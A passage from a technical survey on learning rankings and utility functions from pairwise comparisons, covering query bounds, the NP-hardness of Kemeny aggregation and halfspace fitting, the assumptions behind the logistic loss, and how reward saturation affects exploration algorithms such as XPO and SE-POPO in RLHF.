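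Suppose 1,000 drinks differ only in sweetness, so d = 1. Comparing two drinks shows whether the judge's ideal sweetness lies above or below the midpoint between them. The 499,500 pairs have at most 499,500 different midpoints, which cut the line into at most 499,501 intervals. The ranking is the same for every ideal point within an interval, so at most 499,501 of the 1,000! orders are possible. Since log₂(499,501) is just under 19, a binary search over the midpoints finds the whole ranking with at most 19 comparisons.

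In more dimensions, each comparison shows on which side of a flat boundary the ideal point lies. The boundaries for all pairs cut the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. When the learner adds the nth item, it adds n − 1 new boundaries. The existing boundaries cut each new one into pieces, and every piece splits a cell in two. With Q(n, d) for the number of rankings, this gives

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1).

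The solution grows like n^(2d) / (2^d d!), so the number of possible rankings is polynomial in n for any fixed number of features, and its logarithm is about 2d log₂ n for large n. For 1,000 items with ten features, the lower bound on comparisons drops from about 8,530 to about 168.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this bound on average. It adds items to the ranking one at a time, in random order. It requests a comparison only when earlier answers don't already imply the result, which happens when the boundary for that pair cuts through the region where the ideal point must lie. That region shrinks quickly, and after k items the chance that a given pair still needs a comparison is roughly proportional to d/k². The next item forms k pairs, so it needs about d/k comparisons, and adding these up over all items gives a total proportional to d log n.

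In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice as many comparisons as the lower bound. It also selects which comparisons to make in polynomial time.

A learner that chooses its questions at random needs many more of them. To determine the ranking, it must ask about every pair whose boundary forms a side of the final cell, and every cell has at least d sides. If it asks about a random fraction p of all pairs, the chance that it includes all the necessary pairs is at most about p^d. With ten features and 1,000 items, it must ask about at least 93% of the pairs, or about 466,000 of them, to have an even chance of finding the ranking.

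The d log n result is an average over all possible rankings, and it assumes the judge never errs. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of items contain a cell with n − 1 sides, and confirming that the ideal point lies there takes at least n − 1 questions. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, and repeating a question gives an independent answer, the average number of questions grows like d log² n.

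When a single judge would only repeat the same answer, Jamieson and Nowak have the learner ask about other items instead. To decide between A and B, the learner compares both with items that probably rank between them and takes a vote. This also requires about d log² n questions, but it guarantees only an approximately correct ranking.

They tried this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. With two features per signal, the algorithm queried 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings contradicted 31% of the judgments. Even when fitted to all the data, the two-feature description contradicted 23%, so most of the error came from the features or from inconsistent judgments. The rest came from not querying every pair.

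### Predicting answers and recovering a utility

To rate new outcomes, a learner needs more than a ranking of the old ones. Ge and colleagues study linear utilities with m features and non-negative weights that add up to one. They distinguish predicting which of two new options has the higher utility from recovering the weights. They also distinguish passive learning, in which the pairs are drawn at random from a distribution, from active learning, in which the learner designs the pairs.

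| Goal and judge | Random pairs | Pairs the learner designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict preferences, no mistakes | order (m + log(1/δ))/ε | efficient |
| Predict preferences, noisy answers | efficient only for some distributions | efficient under conditions on the noise |
| Recover weights, no mistakes | can be impossible | order m log(√m/ε) |
| Recover weights, Bradley-Terry noise | order (m + log(1/δ))/ε² if the pairs vary in every direction | polynomial |

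Here δ is the allowed chance of failure and ε is the allowed error, measured as the share of wrong predictions in the first two rows and as the distance from the true weights in the last two. With ten features and δ and ε both set to 0.01, about 1,500 random comparisons are enough to predict preferences, ignoring constants. This is far fewer than Jamieson and Nowak's 466,000 because a learner that is allowed to get 1% of the pairs wrong doesn't need to find every side of the cell.

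Noise can make prediction hard when the pairs are nearly tied. Each answer is then close to a coin flip, but a wrong prediction counts as much as it would for a pair that is far apart. Ge and colleagues prove that, with noisy answers, no polynomial number of samples is enough for all distributions of pairs. They also prove that a polynomial number is enough for distributions that do not concentrate on near-ties.

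Recovering the weights from random pairs can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a flat's utility is w times its size plus (1 − w) times its quietness, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. If one flat in every pair is both larger and quieter, the judge picks it whatever w is. The learner can predict every answer from this distribution but never finds out how the judge trades size against quietness. Under Bradley-Terry noise, by contrast, the learner can infer the difference in utility from how often the judge picks the better flat, and can calculate w from enough such differences.

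A learner that can design the pairs does not need noise to find w. It first asks the judge to compare a flat that is 0.3 larger than some standard flat with one that is 0.3 quieter, and the answer shows whether w is above 1/2. If it is, the learner next compares a flat that is 0.1 larger with one that is 0.3 quieter, which shows whether w is above 3/4. Each answer halves the remaining range, much as a series of lotteries would. Ge and colleagues' algorithm does this for each dimension of the weights in turn. With ten features and an error of 0.01, it needs about 80 questions, ignoring constants, whereas the bound for random pairs with Bradley-Terry noise is about 150,000.

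The algorithm handles a noisy judge by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. As the search closes in on the true weights, the two options become nearly equal, and the majority may stay unclear. The algorithm uses this too, because an unclear majority shows that the true weights lie close to the boundary it is testing.

All of this requires options with exactly the right features. A market researcher can describe a hypothetical flat with them, but nobody knows how to write an answer that is 0.1 more polite than another, and a robot can only show runs it can carry out. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) reviews ways of choosing questions for human decision-makers. Some keep the set of all weights that fit the answers so far and use its centre to choose the next question. Others allow a limited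 number of answers to be wrong, or maintain a probability distribution over the weights.

Most preference data come from pairs chosen without such precise control. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that make those data more useful. One is a large margin, meaning that the options' utilities differ enough that a small error would not reverse their order. The other, which they call connectivity, measures whether two utility functions that disagree about the outcomes of interest also disagree about the pairs in the data. If the functions agree on those pairs, the data cannot distinguish between them.

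They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, a dataset with smaller margins but much higher connectivity to the test data, gave 78.4%, and UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, 10,000 comparisons from some sources produced clearly more accurate models than the same number from others.

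### Utilities over bundles

Sometimes the outcomes are bundles of items, such as the goods in a shopping basket. With n items there are 2^n possible bundles, over a billion for n = 30, so the learner cannot rank them all. If a bundle's utility is the sum of its items' utilities, the utility function is again linear with n features. But a second umbrella is usually worth less than the first. Economists model such diminishing returns with submodular functions, where an item never adds more to a bundle than it would to any smaller bundle contained in it.

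Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how to learn these utilities from an unerring judge. Their algorithm has no numeric scale, so it builds a substitute:

1. It draws a small random sample of bundles, called landmarks, and sorts them by comparison.
2. It draws a larger sample and uses comparisons to find the place of each bundle among the landmarks.
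3. For every pair of landmarks, it looks for weights on the items and a threshold that separate the bundles below the lower landmark from those above the upper one.
4. It keeps the pairs for which such a separation exists, and discards any pair that encloses another.
5. To compare two new bundles, it looks for a separation that puts them on opposite sides.

The third step has to try every pair of landmarks, because the learner cannot determine from comparisons alone which landmarks are far enough apart to guarantee a separation.

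The algorithm needs n/ε³ sampled bundles, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the share of pairs it may get wrong. With ε and the chance of failure both set to 0.1, it uses about 90 landmarks, so a binary search places each bundle among them with about seven comparisons. The number of comparisons is therefore polynomial in n, even though the number of outcomes is exponential.

The guarantee is weak, however, because it covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth at least √n times as much as the other. With 100 items, that means ten times as much. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with a polynomial number of samples can reduce this factor much below the cube root of n for all submodular utilities. The use of comparisons does not seem to be the cause, since even with numeric values for the sampled bundles, they know of no way to approximate every submodular utility to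 within a factor better than √n.

The guarantee needs a smaller gap between bundle values when the utility has more structure. Balcan and colleagues show that a factor of 1/(1 − κ) is enough, where the curvature κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a submodular utility is from a plain sum. At κ = 0.5, the guarantee covers any two bundles whose values differ by at least a factor of two. If only groups of up to k items affect one another's value, the guarantee needs no gap, but the number of sampled bundles rises to about n^k/ε². For 100 items that interact only in pairs, n^k is 10,000.

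## The running time of fitting rankings and utilities

Once the judge has answered all the questions, the learner has to turn the answers into a ranking or a utility function. If the answers are consistent, the learner can rank the items quickly, in time proportional to the total number of items and answers. It draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, then repeatedly picks an item that no arrow points to, puts it next in the ranking, and removes it and its arrows. If the answers contradict one another, no ranking fits them all, and the learner has to choose which answers to override.

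### Overriding as few answers as possible

Suppose a judge compares each pair of four items once. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. These answers contain a loop (A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A), so every ranking contradicts at least one of them. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only "D beats A", and every other ranking contradicts at least two answers.

Counting wins is simpler but less reliable. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. If both ties break the wrong way, the ranking is B, A, D, C, which contradicts three of the six answers.

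Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is the minimum feedback arc set problem. An arc is an arrow, and the feedback arcs are those that point from a lower-ranked item back to a higher-ranked one. A computer can check all 24 rankings of four items, but 30 items have about 2.7 × 10^32 rankings. A computer can cut the work to roughly 2^n steps for n items by storing the best ranking of every subset of the items, which takes about a billion steps for 30 items but 10^30 for 100.

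When several judges each rank all the items, the corresponding goal is the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest disagreements with the judges, summed over all judges and pairs. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that finding it is the same problem with weights on the arrows. If five judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, the arrow from A to B has weight 3, because ranking B above A creates three more disagreements about this pair than ranking A above B.

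### Hard in the worst case

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Judges' rankings can produce any pattern of arrows, because two judges can produce a single arrow from A to B. One ranks A first, B second and then everything else in some order. The other ranks everything else in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. They disagree about every pair except A and B, so only that arrow remains. The general feedback arc set problem is NP-hard, and any instance of it can be turned into a Kemeny problem by using two such judges for each arrow.

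Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that four judges are enough to make the problem hard. These constructions leave many pairs tied and therefore without an arrow. When one judge answers once about every pair, there are no ties, and the arrows form a graph called a tournament. Alon proved in 2006 that the problem is still NP-hard for tournaments, which had been an open question since 1992.

The case of three judges stayed open until July 2026, when Peters and, independently, Madarasi proved it NP-hard in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the first version of Peters's proof. The proof starts from Max Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node becomes six large blocks of items whose arrows form loops. Two of the block orders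 with the fewest disagreements represent the two groups. Each link adds two more items, which cause fewer disagreements if the link's ends are in different groups, so the best ranking gives the best split.

Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy if more than two thirds of the judges agree about every pair. The majority's choices then contain no loops, and following them gives the only Kemeny ranking. This is because a single judge's ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a loop of three items, so on average those choices have the support of at most two thirds of the judges. When the agreement is exactly two thirds, the problem is NP-hard. Even checking whether a given ranking is the best one is hard with three judges.

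NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the answers people actually give may still be easy to rank. For a network of ten nodes, Peters's construction needs almost 900 million items, arranged in a particular way. NP-hardness also doesn't prevent an algorithm from quickly finding a ranking that is nearly the best.

The hardness depends on the goal as well as the kind of feedback. A learner can sort items by their average numeric scores or, just as quickly, by the number of pairwise comparisons they win. But if it used the scores only to find the ranking with the fewest disagreements, it would have a Kemeny problem again.

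### Nearly the best ranking

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, prove that if the judge has compared every pair, sorting by wins contradicts at most five times as many answers as the best ranking. They also construct tournaments where the factor comes arbitrarily close to five, no matter how ties are broken.

A random method does better on average. Ailon (2006), in *Studies in Algorithms*, describes KwikSort, which he developed with Charikar and Newman. It works like the standard sorting algorithm quicksort:

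1. Pick one item at random as the pivot.
2. Put every item that beat the pivot before it, and every item that lost to the pivot after it.
3. Rank each of the two groups in the same way, with a new random pivot for each.

In the four-item example, choosing B or C as the first pivot leads to the best ranking, A, B, C, D, which contradicts one answer. If A is the first pivot, D goes before it and B and C go after it, which gives D, A, B, C and contradicts two answers. Choosing D first also leads to a ranking that contradicts two answers. The average over the four possible first pivots is 1.5 contradicted answers.

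On average, KwikSort contradicts at most three times as many answers as the best ranking does. It contradicts the answer "X beats Y" only when the pivot is an item that beat X and lost to Y, because Y then goes before the pivot and X after it. These three items form a loop. Let p be the probability that a given loop causes a contradiction. The expected number of contradictions is the sum of p over all loops of three. Each item in a loop is equally likely to be the pivot, so the loop causes a contradiction of each of its three answers with probability p/3. A run can contradict an answer only once, so these probabilities for any one answer, summed over the loops that contain it, are at most 1. The best ranking must contradict at least one answer in every loop, so it contradicts at least as many answers as the sum of p/3 over all loops, which is a third of KwikSort's average.

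With several judges, KwikSort can use the majority's choices, and its average number of disagreements is at most twice the minimum. Picking one judge's ranking at random has the same guarantee. The two methods do badly on different inputs, and Ailon shows that the better of the two results is on average within a factor of 11/7 (about 1.57) of the minimum. A version of KwikSort that first solves a linear program, combined with a random judge's ranking, lowers this factor to 4/3.

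Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), in *How to Rank with Few Errors*, give an approximation scheme, a method that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of contradictions. It starts from a ranking produced by a simpler algorithm and moves single items as long as this reduces the contradictions. It then splits the ranking at a random point, with at least a third of the items on each side, and improves each part separately. It also re-ranks the whole list with another algorithm, which exceeds the minimum by at most a small fraction of n² contradictions, and keeps the better result. Re-ranking works well when even the best ranking contradicts a large share of the answers. When the best ranking contradicts few answers, most items are already near their proper places, so splitting the list adds few contradictions.

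The scheme's running time grows as n^6, where n is the number of items, and is doubly exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed excess over the minimum. At ε = 0.1, even without the constants and logarithms in the exponent, one term is 2^(2^10), or about 10^308. The result shows that polynomial time is enough to get within any fixed ε of the minimum, but nobody could run the algorithm at ε = 0.1.

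All these guarantees need an answer about every pair. Skipping some pairs saves the judge's time but can make the computation harder. If some pairs have no answer, the best ratio that Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy report grows like log n × log log n, and getting within a factor of about 1.36 is NP-hard. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) cites a stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor if the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely studied but unproven assumption in complexity theory, is true.

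### When the judge's mistakes are random

In the worst case, the wrong answers can form a pattern that misleads the algorithm. Random mistakes are easier to handle, because comparing an item with many others gives a good idea of its position. In *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007), the judge compares every pair once, and each answer is independently right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. With high probability, their algorithm finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, in polynomial time.

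This ranking usually differs from the true order, since the learner has only one noisy answer about each pair of neighbours. But Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, no item ends up more than a constant times log n places from its true position. Their algorithm uses this bound by adding the items one at a time. Each new item can shift the others by only about log n places, so the algorithm can ignore rankings far from the current one. If no item has to move more than k places, finding the best ranking takes about n² × 2^(6k) steps, which is a power of n when k is proportional to log n.

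The power grows like 1/γ⁴, however, and the constants in the proof put it in the millions even for a judge who is right 90% of the time. An algorithm in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) needs only about n² log log n steps, or roughly two million for 1,000 items, ignoring constants. It also works when the judge has compared only some of the pairs, but its guarantee on the ranking's accuracy is slightly weaker. It assumes that the better item wins with the same probability in every pair, and that this probability is not too close to one half. A Bradley-Terry judge doesn't meet this condition, because the better of two nearly equal items wins only slightly more than half the time.

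### Linear utilities and halfspaces

Contradictory answers cause a similar difficulty when the learner fits a linear utility, a weighted sum of features, instead of a ranking. Suppose flat A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for quietness, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the judge prefers A, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy

0.3w₁ − 0.4w₂ > 0.

This condition depends only on the difference between the two flats' features, (0.3, −0.4). Each comparison is therefore a point at that difference, labelled with the judge's choice. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and they fit the judge's answer if the point lies on the correct side. Machine learning researchers call the problem of finding such weights "learning a halfspace", where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

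Each answer gives a linear inequality like the one above. If the answers are consistent, linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that satisfy them all. Now suppose the judge also prefers a flat that is 0.2 smaller and 0.1 quieter than another. This answer requires w₂ to be more than twice w₁, whereas the first required w₁ to be at least a third larger than w₂. No positive weights satisfy both, so the learner must override one of the answers. The number of possible sets of answers to override grows exponentially with the number of answers.

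Johnson and Preparata showed in 1978 that finding the halfspace that misclassifies the fewest points is NP-hard. In 2006 Guruswami and Raghavendra, and separately Feldman and colleagues, proved that even finding a very poor approximation is hard when the errors are arbitrary. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) strengthens this result, implying that even if some weights fit 99% of the answers, finding weights that fit 51% of them is NP-hard. Almost any weights, or the same weights with all their signs reversed, fit at least 50%, so 51% is barely better than guessing. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) extends the result to learners that may also use products of a fixed number of features.

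These theorems concern labelled points in general, but comparisons can produce all of the hard cases. If the judge compares every other item with one baseline whose features are all zero, the difference vectors are the items' features. An extra feature, equal to 1 for every item except the baseline, supplies the threshold needed for halfspaces whose boundary does not pass through the origin.

As with rankings, typical cases may be much easier than the worst case. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) describes efficient algorithms that handle arbitrary errors, but only for limited classes of distributions, such as points spread evenly over the space.

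With numeric scores, the usual method is least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This sum is a convex function of the weights, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. The learner can find the minimum by solving a system of linear equations, one per feature, whatever errors the scores contain. However, one absurd score can pull the weights far from their true values. Least squares avoids NP-hardness partly because of what it minimises, since finding weights that exactly match as many scores as possible is also NP-hard.

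### What the logistic loss assumes

Comparisons also lead to a convex problem if the learner stops counting contradicted answers and fits the Bradley-Terry model instead. Let m be the predicted utility of the option that the judge chose minus that of the other option. The logistic loss for this answer is

ln(1 + exp(−m)),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. It is 0.31 if the model agrees with the judge by a margin of 1, 0.69 if it predicts a tie, and 1.31 if it disagrees by 1. The curve bends upwards everywhere, and m is a linear function of the weights, so the total loss over all answers is convex. Standard methods such as gradient descent can find the minimum efficiently.

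By contrast, a single answer's contribution to the number of contradicted answers jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as m becomes negative, and then stays flat, so an algorithm can't use it to determine which way to change the weights. The logistic loss does provide a direction, but its penalty for a contradicted answer grows with the predicted gap in utility, so a few answers can outweigh many others.

For example, suppose quietness is the only feature. In nine comparisons, the judge prefers the flat that is 0.1 units quieter. In a tenth, the judge mistakenly picks a flat that is 2 units noisier. Any positive weight on quietness fits nine of the ten answers. But the logistic loss is lowest at a weight of about −0.6, which fits only the mistaken answer. The mistake has so much influence because the two flats in that comparison differ twenty times as much as the flats in each of the other nine.

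Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a mistake would be rare if quietness mattered to the judge. If the judge makes independent mistakes at the rates the model predicts, the weights that minimise the loss approach the true weights as the number of answers grows. If the mistakes are arbitrary, the computation is still easy, but the resulting weights may contradict far more answers than necessary. The convex loss replaces the original problem with an easier one, and the assumption about the judge makes their solutions agree.

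The same applies to rankings. When each of the four items in the earlier example has its own utility, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A and B the same utility, and C and D a utility 1.10 lower. The fit depends only on each item's number of wins, because the judge compared every pair equally often. It is quick to compute, but it does not identify A, B, C, D as the ranking with the fewest contradictions.

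If some weights fit every answer with no ties, the loss has no minimum, because doubling those weights increases every margin and lowers the loss further. The learner then needs to limit the size of the weights or penalize large ones.

Least squares and the logistic loss are convex only when the predicted utility is a linear function of the weights being fitted, which it is not in a neural network. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function, but averaging the two sets of weights generally gives a worse fit. If the loss were convex, the average would fit at least as well as the originals. Training a neural reward model is therefore a non-convex problem whether the judge gives scores or comparisons. The computational advantage of least squares over counting contradicted answers does not carry over to the models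 that developers use in RLHF.

### Dropping the link function

A learner can assume less about the judge than the Bradley-Terry model does. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that the items have a true order and that, if A ranks above B, A beats any third item at least as often as B does. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition, as do many judges whose answers fit no link function.

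The learner must estimate the probability that each item beats each other item. A Bradley-Terry fit uses about n²/2 answers to estimate n utilities, and the average squared error of its probabilities shrinks like 1/n. Shah and colleagues prove that the weaker assumption allows the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, so the extra flexibility requires little extra data.

The estimator with this guarantee is slow to compute because it requires finding the best fit over all possible orders of the items, which is no longer a convex problem. Shah and colleagues analyse a polynomial-time alternative, but its average squared error shrinks only like 1/√n. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the slow estimator's probabilities would typically be off by one percentage point and the fast one's by ten. Liu and Moitra improved the polynomial-time rate to about n^(−5/6) in 2020, which would make the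 typical error about two points.

### Preferences that depend on other choices

Some preferences are conditional. For example, a diner may prefer white wine with fish but red wine with meat. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes such preferences without numbers. For each attribute, such as the wine, it lists which other attributes the preference depends on and which value the judge prefers in each case, with everything else equal.

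For linear utilities, a linear program can quickly determine whether any weights fit all the answers. For CP-nets, however, *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) reports that it is NP-hard to decide whether any network fits a given set of comparisons, even if the network has no circular dependencies and each attribute depends on only a small, fixed number of others. The problem remains hard when the two outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two attributes. In such a comparison, the answer may not show which attribute mattered. If the judge prefers fish with white wine to meat with red wine, the reason could be the dish or the wine.

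When the two outcomes differ in only one attribute, each answer gives one entry in the network's lists. The same paper reports that a learner can find an approximately correct network from these comparisons in polynomial time.

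## How a wide range of rewards makes comparisons uninformative

Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model is quick, but the quality of the answers limits the fit, and a very one-sided comparison gives little information about how far apart two outcomes are. The preference-to-reward interface can easily produce such comparisons because its baseline comes from a random policy, and as the learner improves, its runs beat that baseline almost every time.

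### The flat end of the logistic curve

Suppose a language model can give two good responses to a prompt, with rewards of 9 and 10, and the judge compares each with a poor response whose reward is 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge picks the poor response about once in 8,100 comparisons with the first and once in 22,000 with the second, so the good responses' win rates differ by about 0.00008. The learner therefore needs on the order of 10,000 comparisons before it can expect to see any difference between them. Identifying the better response with 98% reliability takes well over 100,000 comparisons of each.

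If the judge compares the two good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 17 comparisons give the same reliability. The utility gap between the two good responses is 1 in both cases, and only the response each is compared with has changed.

Numeric scores avoid this problem as long as their noise is the same at every level. If each score is typically off by 2, about 34 scores per response are enough to identify the better one, and the same number would be enough for responses worth 0 and 1. The problem returns if the scale has a maximum, because a judge may give both responses the top score.

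This flattening of the curve is called saturation. Measuring utility in smaller units can't remove it, because the judge's consistency sets the unit. A difference of 1 always means the better option wins 73% of the time. With a range of 10, the judge picks the best outcome over the worst about 22,000 times for every mistake. Such ranges are plausible when one response is right and the other is plainly wrong.

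### The slope factor

If the better of two options wins with probability p, the slope of the logistic curve at that point is p(1 − p). The slope factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope in the possible range. When utilities differ by at most D,

κ = e^D + 2 + e^(−D).

| Largest difference D | Win rate of the better option | κ | κ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 26 |
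| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The bound on comparisons in Wang and colleagues' reduction includes a factor of 1/α², which equals κ². In the earlier example with 50 state-action pairs, the bound was 250,000/α². This is about 6.5 million comparisons if the judge compares single steps whose utilities differ by at most 1. If the judge instead compares whole runs of five steps, whose totals can differ by 5, and nothing else in the bound changes, it is 5.7 billion. Each further step adds 1 to the range, which multiplies κ² by about 7.4. At a horizon of 20, κ² is about 2 × 10^17.

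For the logistic curve, a calculation with the actual variance of the answers gives a number of comparisons proportional to κ rather than κ², which is still exponential in the range. The κ² bound assumes that answers vary as much as coin flips. An error in the estimated win rate becomes an error up to κ times as large in the estimated utility, and reducing the error by a factor of κ takes κ² times as many answers. But the answers to a one-sided question hardly vary, so fewer are needed.

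However, κ describes the least informative comparison the learner could make, and the learner may not have to make it. To choose between the responses worth 9 and 10, the learner doesn't have to estimate how far either is above 0.

### An exponential that seemed unavoidable

For several years, the guarantees for preference-based algorithms didn't reflect this. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists three algorithms from 2021 to 2024 whose regret bounds over T rounds grow like κd√T for linear rewards with d features. Analyses of language models usually write R_max for the range of rewards, and their bounds grew exponentially with R_max. One algorithm with such a bound was XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model,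 the model before preference training. Xie and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could avoid the exponential growth, and apparently suspected that none could.

Chen and colleagues answered the question in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, with an algorithm called SE-POPO. They attribute the exponential scaling to the choice of model that supplies the second response in each comparison. If that model is weak, the first response wins almost every time, even when it is far from the best possible response.

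Optimistic algorithms such as XPO look for a reward function that fits the answers and also gives the best policy a high reward. POPO, the inner procedure of SE-POPO, replaces the high reward with a high win rate against a fixed comparison policy. Against an opponent worth 0, raising the estimated value of a response from 9 to 10 adds 1 to the usual bonus but only 0.00008 to POPO's. POPO therefore adds little bonus for exploring differences that the judge's answers could not reveal. Its errors are also measured in win rates, which can be estimated directly from comparisons, so this stage of the analysis doesn't divide by the slope of the curve. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in win rate compared with the best policy grows like √(dT).

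A policy can often beat a weak opponent and still earn much less reward than the best policy, so SE-POPO regularly replaces the opponent. It runs POPO in intervals of a fixed number of rounds and uses the policy from each interval as the opponent in the next. The number of intervals is R_max, rounded up.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, the first opponent has a reward of 0, and each interval ends with a response whose win rate against the current opponent is ten percentage points below that of the best response. The first interval ends with a response that wins 90% of the time, so its reward is 2.2. Each interval's final response becomes the next opponent, and the next four intervals reach rewards of 4.4, 6.5, 8.4 and 9.4. If the opponent's reward had stayed at 0, the learner would have had to estimate win rates to within about 0.004 percentage points to be sure of reaching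 9.4.

A lemma, which Chen and colleagues call a preference-to-reward reduction, turns the final win rates back into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is worth at most 1 more than y′, then

u(y*) − u(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Under this condition, y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* is only slightly better than y, and y is close to y′ in value, both win rates against y′ lie on the steep part of the curve. If y* is much better than y, its win rate is clearly higher, and because the utility gap can't exceed R_max, the difference in win rates times a multiple of R_max is enough to bound the gap. With R_max = 10, the lemma multiplies a shortfall in win rate by 200, whereas the conversion factor for the responses worth 9 and 10 was almost 13,000 against the opponent worth 0.

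### What SE-POPO guarantees and how it performed

The final theorem states that SE-POPO finds an ε-optimal policy with

Õ(d R_max^7 log(N/δ) / ε²)

samples, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The main proof assumes that the win probabilities are linear functions of d known features, and an appendix covers more general models.

The theorem settles how fast the number of rounds has to grow with R_max, but for moderate ranges its R_max^7 bound is no better than the older ones. A regret bound of κd√T implies about κ²d²/ε² rounds, and κ² is roughly exp(2R_max). Ignoring constants, R_max^7 falls below exp(2R_max) only once R_max exceeds about 6.6, where the judge favours the best outcome over the worst by more than 700 to 1. At a range of 10, R_max^7 is about 50 times smaller.

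Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO that leaves out part of the bonus, because computing that part requires the model to generate extra responses during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a reward model in place of a human judge. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO had no exploration bonus in this test.

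| After three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues consider the tests with the same judge more relevant than public benchmarks, where a different model scores the answers. But on the held-out prompts, SE-POPO leads XPO by only 0.3 percentage points. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same win rates, each with a spread of about half a point, so a lead of that size could be chance. SE-POPO's lead on AlpacaEval is larger than the spread that paper reports for the benchmark.

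A separate test that varied the opponent gives clearer evidence about saturation. Chen and colleagues trained two models with DPO, one on comparisons between two responses from the latest model and the other on comparisons where the second response always came from the reference model. After three iterations, the two models beat the reference model at similar rates, 91.2% and 89.4%, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, but its text and main results support this order.) The win rate against the weak reference model had itself saturated, so it hid most of the difference between the two models.

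Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs that differ in ways earlier comparisons have barely covered. It reached 74.1% on the held-out prompts and 41.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.2% and 40.1 for POPO. In programming tasks, where the preferred program was the one that passed more tests, DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems, while the other methods solved about 15%. But its regret bound is again exponential in the size of the reward weights, because the bonus width in the theory is divided by the smallest slope.

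### Sampling rules that waste comparisons

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that for two sampling rules, a tighter proof could not remove the exponential. In their setting, as in most RLHF, the learner maximises the reward minus β times a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the reference model.

One of the rules comes from an algorithm called VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and measures rewards relative to a calibration policy chosen in advance. Li and Yan consider three responses, worth 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the calibration policy always gives the good response, and the first comparison involves only the two poor ones, so it provides no information about the good one. The most optimistic assumption is then that both poor responses are far better than the good one, because this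 implies the largest gain over the calibration policy. The learner keeps comparing the poor responses with each other, which can never correct the mistake.

With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner allows for, and the learner loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, which Li and Yan cite as a typical value in practice, it is more than 10^21. This happens because the learner keeps requesting comparisons of one pair when its uncertainty is about another. Saturation is not the cause, since the true rewards differ by only 1.

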